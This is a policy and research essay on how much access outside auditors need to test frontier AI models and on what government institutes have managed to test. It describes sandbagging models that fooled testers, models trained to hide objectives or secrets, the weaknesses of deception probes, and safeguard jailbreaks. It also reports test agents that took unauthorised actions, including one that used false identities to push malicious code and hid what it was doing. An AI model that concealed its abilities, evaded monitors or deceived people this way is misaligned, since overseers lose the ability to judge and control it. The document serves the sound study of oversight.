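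In a process review, the developer shares a record of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response. Suppose its staff see alarming passages in the chain of thought and add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be reasonable, but doing it every time something alarming appears comes close to training the model to hide its reasoning. An outsider who looked at any one dataset might see nothing wrong.

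Training data is easier to protect than algorithmic tricks. It is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. An algorithmic trick may fit in a sentence, and a tester who has learned it can't unlearn it. Apollo Research suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. It also points out that outsiders can do this work during training, so it need not delay a release.

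Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to see during training. Nobody has yet watched a schemer emerge in ordinary training, so nobody knows quite how to test for one, and a model that hid its goals from the start would defeat these assessments too. Apollo Research also intends to carry out such assessments itself. The case for process reviews looks the strongest because it doesn't depend on scheming. It assumes only that developers in a hurry will fix a problem's symptoms rather than its cause.

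Faults can also do harm before release if the developer's staff already use the model internally. Testing at launch is too late to prevent this. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals instead, for example when a model in training outperforms the previous best, or when a developer gives a released model new tools.

### The case for black-box access

Cen and Alur have a different emphasis. They ask what each kind of evidence proves, and conclude that auditors should at least get black-box access, whatever else they see. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices, so an auditor who studies only these can't say how the finished system will behave. Querying the system gives direct evidence about what people will use.

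They find that this kind of test has several practical advantages. It exposes few secrets, and auditors can use it before release and try situations that haven't yet come up. The same test works on different models and still works after a developer changes the architecture, so audits can be cheap, frequent and comparable. That would be hard to achieve with deep investigations, each designed around one company's systems.

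Black-box access can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Cen and Alur don't claim that it is always enough. They treat an audit as a statistical test to decide how much more access an auditor needs. Let g(f) measure how far a model f exceeds some limit, so the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. If the auditor presumes compliance, she must gather enough evidence to reject that presumption, and the developer does best by handing over as little as possible. If she presumes noncompliance, g(f) > 0, the developer must supply the evidence to change her mind. A rule that made developers demonstrate safety before release would therefore give them a reason to offer access that testers otherwise have to plead for.

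Cen and Alur's main disagreement with Apollo Research rests on their assumption that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". They contrast this with auditing a company's human recruiters, who could behave better while the auditor watched. The assumption is reasonable for the hiring software they mostly discuss, which scores a job application the same way whoever sends it. But the o3 experiment suggests that a recent language model can behave more like the recruiters. Black-box access is still the right place to start for such models, and how much more access a team needs depends on what it wants to know.

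| Safety question | Least access that could answer it | What testers would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Can ordinary users get dangerous help from the released product? | Black-box queries to the release version, with its filters on | The developer won't change the model or the filters afterwards |
| How much harm could the model do if its safeguards failed? | A helpful-only version with filters off, fine-tuning, the raw chain of thought and time to build good tests | The model tried its best, and the tests brought out what it can do |
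| Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? | The ability to edit its chain of thought, or access to activations and a way to suppress its awareness | The intervention changed the model's awareness and nothing else |
| Did training or internal use produce a fault that the final model hides? | Earlier checkpoints, a record of what the developer changed during training, incident logs and staff who can explain them | The records are complete |

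## How much more do testers find with deeper access?

Researchers can estimate how much deeper access raises p, a team's chance of finding a fault, by building models whose faults they know and varying what the testers see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three of the auditor's resources together: access to the model's internals, number of queries, and computing power.

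The auditor in these experiments was a probe, a small neural network that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained to answer one question about the model under test. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the activations in the hidden layers, which are the model's intermediate computations, one layer at a time. More computing power meant a probe with more parameters. The researchers trained probes for every combination of the three resources and repeated each one 64 times with different random seeds.

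Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of men and women a hiring model would interview. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true gap. Full access to the internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs more of them.

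In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The substitute reversed the model's answer but showed about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, here the chance that a probe rates a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

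Probes that saw only the answers scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Averaged over all the data and computing budgets, access to the score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05. The total of about 0.69 is well above guessing but far from reliable. The task was also easier because the imaginary developer handed over the substitute input's real internals. A developer that invented internals to fit the query might be harder to catch, though Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers would be difficult.

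### Catching a language model in a lie

The third task used four language models with downloadable weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes with instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and answered a question incorrectly that it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

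| Transcripts for training the probe | AUROC with no hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Giving the probe one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, added about 0.13 on average. With that layer, 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A tester with these questions should therefore ask for one layer and a decent number of transcripts before using any goodwill to ask for the rest.

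The gain from full access varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. A regulator who based access requirements on Gemma would have asked for too little access to Mistral's model.

Goyal and colleagues then tried the probes on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. In one, the model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed-answer lies, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts of the original kind slightly lowered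 the average on the new ones, perhaps because the probes were learning to recognise the instruction to lie rather than the lying itself.

The 0.67 is probably the better guide to real testing, because a tester who worries that a new model is deceiving people usually doesn't have thousands of labelled examples of how it does so. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related weakness in earlier probes. They separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but they partly reacted to conversations that were merely about deception. The deception was also visible in the transcripts, so a careful reader might not have needed the probes.

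Researchers disagree about how far better training can improve deception probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found so much variety among the kinds of deception in existing tests that a single universal probe looks hard to build. *Telling FIBS* (2026) had more encouraging results. It trained larger probes on a big, varied collection of falsehoods and tried them on long tasks in which a model might carry out sabotage. The best probes beat black-box monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. More training data helped here but hurt slightly in Goyal and colleagues' transfer tests, most likely because their extra transcripts all showed the same kind of lie.

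### Auditing games

Researchers use a probe to check for something they have already thought of. Auditing games test whether people can find a fault without knowing what to look for. One group plants a fault in a model, and another tries to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way training scored its answers, and it had learned to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only query the model failed. This is the clearest evidence that deep access can determine whether testers find a fault. But only one team had limited access, and it might have failed for some other reason. The game also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

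Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later test that gave the same problem to AI agents, which can try it many times without remembering the answer. A single agent solved it 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were both key to solving the problem. Anthropic had also used this problem to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

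A larger experiment was less favourable to white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

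With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. The tool had a second AI model write many varied passages of plain text for the target to continue, and the target's continuations often revealed what its training had contained. White-box tools, which do look inside the model, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained harder not to confess, the agent did worse with these tools than with chat alone.

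Extra tools could lower the agent's success rate because it trusted misleading results. One tool adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, but the adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, a tool produced good evidence, but the agent didn't understand it. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. A white-box tool detected activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about coding.

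Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods worked best, though white-box methods helped too. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. The most effective method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it.

These results support less secretive testing arrangements, but they don't mean that an ordinary customer's access is enough. Some of the best methods require the tester to write part of the model's reply or have the model continue the user's side of the conversation. Cywiński and colleagues class such methods as black-box because they use only text, but note that some go beyond standard access. A developer could grant these privileges without revealing any weights. Neither experiment let the auditor search the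 training data, which may partly explain why deeper access looked more valuable in the game that Marks and colleagues ran.

### When the model's own explanation is enough

Whether a tester needs to look inside a model may depend on whether the model describes itself truthfully. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 720 small language models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one illustration, the model complies with a risky request only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above a threshold. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some were not trained to explain it, and some confidently gave a false explanation, such as saying the user was unauthorised.

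An AI tester saw ten decisions from each model and had to predict the others. Asking the model to explain its decisions worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were truthful. If they were missing or false, the best type of white-box tool, which traces how strongly each part of the input affects the decision, improved the tester's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit.

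Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internals can add for a tester who makes the best possible use of her evidence:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), that the model's internals provide about its decision beyond what the tester already knows from its answers and explanations. If I is zero, the internals can't help. A gain of 5 percentage points requires I to be at least 0.005. The limit is consistent with the result on the fairness task, where the auditor could learn nearly everything she needed from enough answers.

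Real testers don't make perfect use of their evidence, so a white-box tool can help them by more than this. For example, it might prompt a question they could have asked without it. Zhong and colleagues warn that studies may credit a tool with revealing something hidden when the testers hadn't questioned the model well enough. A fair comparison therefore has to give the black-box team good prompts and a similar budget.

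### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that UK AISI worked on with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

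The testing team had the weights of all five models. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations but not train them. It classified only one model correctly. The team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar had learned to imitate a smaller model, so its mistakes looked natural.

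The team had better evidence from probes on Cedar's activations, which had correctly indicated deception, but didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. On other models, the same kind of probe reacted to double negatives. Access had therefore given the team correct evidence, but they lacked a good way to distinguish it from false signals.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained some of them on a single correct solution to a test question and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar's score jumped, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Oak, the other sandbagger, hid its ability only on a hacking test, and the team never trained it on that test. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's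 score rose by about 35 percentage points.

The method can also lead to false accusations. One honest model gained 10 points on a science test after the same training, and the team continued to believe it was sandbagging. But a tester who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is doesn't always have to settle whether it was hiding something, because she can train it and measure what it can do afterwards. The right to fine-tune a model is therefore especially valuable for tests of dangerous abilities.

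The study covered one testing team and five models, so its success rates are weak evidence about testers in general. The other team also trained the sandbagging into the models directly, as a malicious developer might. A model that decided on its own to underperform might be easier to catch if it reasoned about its plan in writing, or harder if it adapted to the tests.

An in-house team did much better on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit on models that the company had trained to sabotage it but not to hide the fact. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones. Concealment probably explains much of the difference in results between the two games, so that difference isn't a good measure of what insiders know.

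### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues' main proposal is that testers and developers should bargain over access, data and computing power together. They draw curves, each connecting the combinations that give equally good audits. If deep access with few queries is on the same curve as shallow access with many queries, the auditor can trade depth of access for number of queries, or the reverse.

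Testers can sometimes compensate for limited access with more data or computing power. On Mistral's model, more transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers. Anthropic's agents went from 13% to 42% with the same access and more computing power. *Telling FIBS* suggests that deeper access can also replace spending, since probes on a model's activations did better than much more expensive monitoring of its text.

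For other questions, a developer who refuses to open its model can't fully make up for it by allowing more queries. In the falsified-answers task, no number of bare answers got the probe above chance. In the lie-detection task, 3,000 transcripts without internals did almost as well on average as 100 with one layer.

Being able to trade one resource for another matters for independence because some resources require less contact with the developer. A tester can run another 10,000 queries from her own office, without meeting the developer's engineers or learning a trade secret. Those queries may be all she needs to study how a model treats different groups. But if the developer provides them free, she depends on it in another way, as METR has acknowledged about its own free model use. A rule that guaranteed testers a budget would avoid this better than a favour from the company.

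### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments compared levels of access on a leading closed model. The classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks took five numbers as input, and Zhong and colleagues' language models had about 2 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their curves may look different for other models and kinds of audit.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, which arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the kind of narrow training they used changes a small, readable part of a model, which could make its faults easier to find. If so, white-box tools might do even worse on natural faults than they did in *AuditBench*. But natural faults might also be harder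 to bring out by questioning the model, which would make looking inside it more useful.

In many of the games, the auditor also knows that there is something to find. Real testers don't, and the sandbagging game shows how much harder the work becomes when some of the models aren't sandbagging. A team that flags every model will catch all the faulty ones, but its results won't help anyone decide which models to release.

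The largest omission in these experiments is outside-the-box access. Anthropic's agents could search training data, but none of the experiments measured what testers gain from incident logs, internal documents or interviews with staff. Goyal and colleagues say their method could include documents, logs and the length of an audit. For example, a developer could give two teams the same model, but give only one team its incident records, then compare what they found. Interviews would be harder to study, because employees who knew they were in an experiment might speak more freely than they would to an assessor whose report could delay a release.

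## What have government institutes learned from testing models before release?

Those experiments left out leading closed models, which government institutes have been testing since early 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable of their time, in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institutes didn't design this work to measure how much access helps, but it does show what developers have agreed to share and what testers managed to do with it.

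### An agreement without terms

On the last day of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss testing. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's official statement from that session, the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models and expressed a "shared ambition" to do so. The statement contains no minimum period or depth of access, and no terms for publishing results.

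British officials described the outcome in stronger terms. A UK government (2023) press release from the same day announced a "ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". According to the UK government summary of the summit, countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of models before release. The session produced no firm promises to UK AISI, but *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggests that later press reports of such promises came from it.

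According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Politico reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI any model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. None of the three had clearly broken a promise, because the statement hadn't specified one. It had given each government a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models developed in its own country. DeepMind is based in London, while the other three companies are American.

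The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. In May 2024, its *Fourth progress report* (2024) confirmed that it had tested a frontier model before release, but did not name the model and promised more detail "in due course". The report also gave results for models that were already public, including that even basic tricks could get past their safeguards. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by then, so a staff shortage probably wasn't the main reason it published so little about the unreleased model.

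### What Google gave its first testers

*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* also reports that DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups, "apparently including UK AISI", but only in versions with safety training. DeepMind reportedly kept the safety filters on for 1.0 Ultra and didn't let testers fine-tune either model.

According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), outside groups testing 1.0 Ultra had black-box access to a December 2023 version for "a number of weeks". They did not get the weights, the model from before safety training, or any way to search the training data. Safety filters were on by default, but testers who used Google's API could turn some of them down or off. Google wanted most of the testing done with filters on, because ordinary users would encounter the model that way. A government worried about determined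 attackers would have wanted most of it done with filters off.

The claim is therefore too strong about the filters but probably right about fine-tuning, which black-box access doesn't normally include. We don't know whether it describes UK AISI's own terms, because Google didn't name its testers, and even if UK AISI was among them, its terms might have differed from the others'. Google gave the testers guidance on scope, but they designed their own methods and wrote their reports independently of the company.

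*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a later Google model. Outside groups spent some weeks with a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025. They could switch off filters no further than any user of AI Studio, Google's public site for developers, and they did not test the final version. Google told TIME magazine that year that it had given UK AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March. Google, the first company to cooperate, had thus released a major model without a government test, and UK AISI had no power to require one.

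### What the institutes asked for

In August 2024 the US institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops methods of measurement, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The memoranda were more definite than the Bletchley statement, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that they were not legally binding. NIST's announcement didn't specify how deep the access would go or how long before a release it would begin.

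By October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute had set out what it needed in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The list included a helpful-only model alongside the version intended for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. The institute also wanted regular talks with the staff who know the model best, and the developer's test results to calibrate its own measurements. DeepMind's published terms for 1.0 Ultra had covered only a small part of this list.

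UK AISI also explained how it would use its time. It starts with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand and devising new attacks. Serious findings then lead to several weeks of work by outside experts or trials with human volunteers. If a developer allows only one week, there is time only for the automated tests, and UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from those alone.

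To cope with tight deadlines, UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its methods before it receives a model, along with a draft of how the report will look and the kinds of claim it expects to make. This should also protect its independence, because a developer that dislikes a result will find it harder to argue that the test was badly chosen if the institute chose it beforehand. Advance planning helps less when a model behaves in a way the institute didn't anticipate, since the follow-up can't be planned ahead of time.

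Testing before release requires trust on both sides, because developers share an unreleased model and the institute exposes its tests to them. The institute wants developers to guarantee that they won't log the tests, because a company that had the questions could, deliberately or not, train a model to pass them. It also wants to tell companies enough about its method to make its results believable and useful, without revealing all of it. To protect the developers' secrets, it uses a code name for each main company and each testing exercise, and limits access to named groups of staff.

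### Two joint reports

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their first detailed joint test in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested a version of the model before its release, during "a limited period of access" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods with the other. They first tried the tests on practice tasks, checked the results by hand for faults in their own set-up, and fixed these before running the full set.

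The biology results depended heavily on that preparation. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in nearly every category of question. When US AISI let it use software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A team without the time to build and debug those tools would have underestimated the model. UK AISI also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings "at this time".

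A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their test of OpenAI's o1. They tested an early version that did not have all the safeguards OpenAI planned for the release, and it often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output. Staff adapted their software to help the model recover from these errors, found that some problems remained, made more corrections and ran everything again.

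| Cyber tests (success in at least one of ten attempts) | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI, "technical non-expert" challenges | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI, "cybersecurity apprentice" challenges | 46% | 46% |

It isn't clear why o1 did worse than an older model on the easier British challenges. It may have been weaker at them, or faults in the early version may have lowered its scores. The institutes acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version. Early access gives testers more time before release, but the version they test may never reach customers.

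In the o1 test, the government institutes also had access to experts that few private evaluators have. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the model's strengths would carry over to real operations. Of the 47 challenges that UK AISI used, 32 were privately developed, so a model was less likely to have seen them in training.

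In both reports, the institutes wrote that their results did not indicate whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had tested a few areas for a short time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a user with more patience or money might get the model to do more. They also expected users to find ways past Claude's safeguards that the institutes had missed. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* nevertheless cites the joint test as part of the company's work with outside experts, so a developer can gain some credit from a government test even when the testers decline to endorse the model.

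In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote that the institute's evaluations of 16 models were not "government safety certificates". *Safety first?*, written in 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that this approach was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. UK AISI agrees that it can't give such assurance. The two differ more on what an institute should do about it, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted more attention to the particular settings in which people use AI.

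### Working on the safeguards together

The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 mainly measured what the models could do. When UK AISI tested Claude's safeguards in 2024, its methods included attacks that were already public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further by letting both institutes work on the defences. They provided "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

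The institutes could use this information to look for weaknesses in the design instead of guessing at the design from the model's refusals. A safeguard often has several layers, and an outsider who sees a refusal can't tell which layer produced it. If one layer fails but another catches the same request, the outsider won't notice the failure. A tester who knows the design can examine each layer separately and tell the engineers which one needs repair.

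The institutes and companies used the testing to find and fix vulnerabilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a UK AISI team that tests models by attacking them. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems it reports and then report back. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and in 2026 Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The repairs evidently haven't made the models hard for experts to break, but they may have made them harder for other people to misuse.

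UK AISI said the deeper access improved its evaluations, but no second team worked without it for comparison. Public accounts of this work have to leave out most of the details because describing a weakness could help an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accounts of the collaboration, and UK AISI directed readers to them, so outsiders learned about the results largely from the companies whose safeguards had failed.

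Joint work on safeguards also carries the risk of closeness that Tirole described, since someone who has spent months helping to repair a filter may be slower to call it inadequate. UK AISI describes part of its role as being a "constructive partner" to developers. It may be able to help developers and judge their safeguards well, but a government could reduce the risk by asking different staff to judge the repaired safeguard.

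### The terms in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the access developers gave outside testers that year. The nonprofit, which campaigns on risks from AI, relied on company documents and developers' survey answers. The table gives the deepest and longest access each developer reported giving any tester, so a government institute may have had less.

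| Developer and model | Deepest access | Longest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version, with no storage of the tests | About a week | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only model with filters off, plus early checkpoints | Two to three weeks | With OpenAI's approval for tests before release; freely for independent tests of the released model |
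| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box, with filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's own staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only model | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only model, with no limit on queries | Not stated | Freely after release |

UK AISI got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. It looked for signs of misalignment, such as the model trying to preserve itself, and changed features of the test environment to see which caused the behaviour. UK AISI and CAISI both tested whether GPT-5 could help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and tested its safeguards. OpenAI's outside testing finished after the model was already in wide use inside the company.

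When OpenAI summarizes outside tests in a system card (the document it publishes with a model), it shows the summary to the testers to check the facts but has the final say over the content. Even if the card is accurate, readers therefore see only what OpenAI chose to include.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, offered the loosest terms in the table. It had worked on general safety evaluations with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which reports to a government ministry. Z.ai's answers concern testers' independence from the company, but those testers may not be independent of the state. For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing before release.

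### Unreleased models and the live internet

By 2026 UK AISI was getting deeper access and publishing sooner. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The Star reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, whereas the public had waited four weeks for its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Speed mattered more with Mythos because most outside researchers couldn't use the model to check Anthropic's claims.

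UK AISI added a partnership with Microsoft in May to test dangerous abilities and safeguards. By August it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft for access to models before release, according to the think tank CEPA. It also tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. SecureBio had four days to examine the same model.

In July, UK AISI tested two models with such filters removed. Over four days, it ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as agents, programs that take many steps on their own towards a goal. It gave them access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure their full abilities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 actions that UK AISI hadn't authorised, in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%).

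In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and tried to persuade one of the project's volunteer maintainers to accept the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no real harm from any of the runs. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported that agents in UK AISI's recent tests had also hidden what they were doing without being told to.

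Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but that doesn't prove it is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison would need to account for how many runs each model had and which tasks it was given. Several of the actions also happened in the same run, so counting actions can make one bad run look like a pattern.

UK AISI learned something it might have missed in a sealed environment, because a simulated project has no real volunteers to deceive and a model that notices the simulation may behave differently. But the people the agents approached had not agreed to take part in a test. A tester who asks a developer to switch off a protection becomes responsible for preventing the harm it guarded against. The tester should restrict what the agent can reach, give it no working passwords it doesn't need, and have it watched by someone who can stop it. These precautions may take up much of a short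 test, so developers need to allow time for them.

Developers and private evaluators have had this problem too. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's evaluations. eWeek reports another case, in which a mistake by the private evaluator Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service. Still, each incident gives developers a defensible reason to refuse the next request for deep access. An institute that can show it contains its tests well is in a stronger position to ask for that access.

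### What the institutes still cannot see

Institutes have mostly gained access to finished or nearly finished models and their safeguards. The Star reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train leading models. Without that information, they can't do the deeper kinds of training-run assessment that Apollo Research proposed, even when they have a helpful-only model and the classifiers are off.

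In 2024 the AI Security Institute acknowledged a second limit, writing that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out the full abilities that a well-motivated attacker could reach. It was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one the developer will release. That would give it more time, but nobody knew how to define a close enough resemblance. The early o1 model had trouble using tools, which suggests how an apparently small difference between versions could distort the results.

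Money limits CAISI much more than UK AISI. The British government has backed UK AISI, which employs about 100 people, with £360 million. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the American one covers a single year and the British one apparently doesn't. But at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, CAISI's whole annual budget would pay for between 17 and 33 of the most limited kind of audit, or at most ten of the next level up. It couldn't examine every important release in depth, even if developers gave it full access.

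### Independence without powers

Government testers are in some ways more independent than private ones, because they don't depend on developers' fees and they choose which risks to study. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes UK AISI's researchers as removed from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. But many of the institute's staff used to work at AI companies, which raises other questions about its independence.

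A government institute is in a weaker position once it has found a problem. The two institutes shared their initial findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with each model's developer before release. This is sensible because engineers can correct errors and fix faults before the public is exposed to them. It also gives the company time to prepare its response, and perhaps to argue over wording, before anyone else knows about the problem. The reports don't show whether either company asked for changes.

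UK AISI also cannot stop a release. If it found a serious fault the day before a launch, it could tell the developer and British ministers, but it would then have to rely on persuasion. As of November 2024, the government planned to give the institute a basis in law but had not yet done so. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan as a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for the institute's work.

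UK AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. This means that q in the earlier worked example differs by audience, since the government may hear everything the institute found while the public hears only a fraction. Such secrecy is reasonable for instructions for making a weapon, but it means that voters can't easily tell whether ministers ignored a warning, and other researchers can't check whether the warning was sound.

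### Scale AI and Meta

A government that can't afford enough testers of its own may hire a company, as the US institute tried. In February 2025 it chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. The institute and Scale's research laboratory would jointly develop tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models once and share the results with safety institutes around the world.

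Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities and would still not meet demand. That was a fair point, given the institute's budget. Smaller developers, which had no agreement with the institute, would also have a way to get tested.

Under the terms, developers could choose whether to take a test and, after seeing the result, whether to send it to the US institute. If developers mostly share their good results, a government that looks only at what it receives will think models are safer than they are. Scale's main business was supplying data for training AI models, so the companies it would assess were also potential customers for its other services.

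In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own leading models, bought a large stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run AI development at Meta. Any other developer that wanted a government-approved test from Scale would now have to show an unreleased model to a company partly owned by a competitor. If Meta wanted one, a company it partly owned would test its model.

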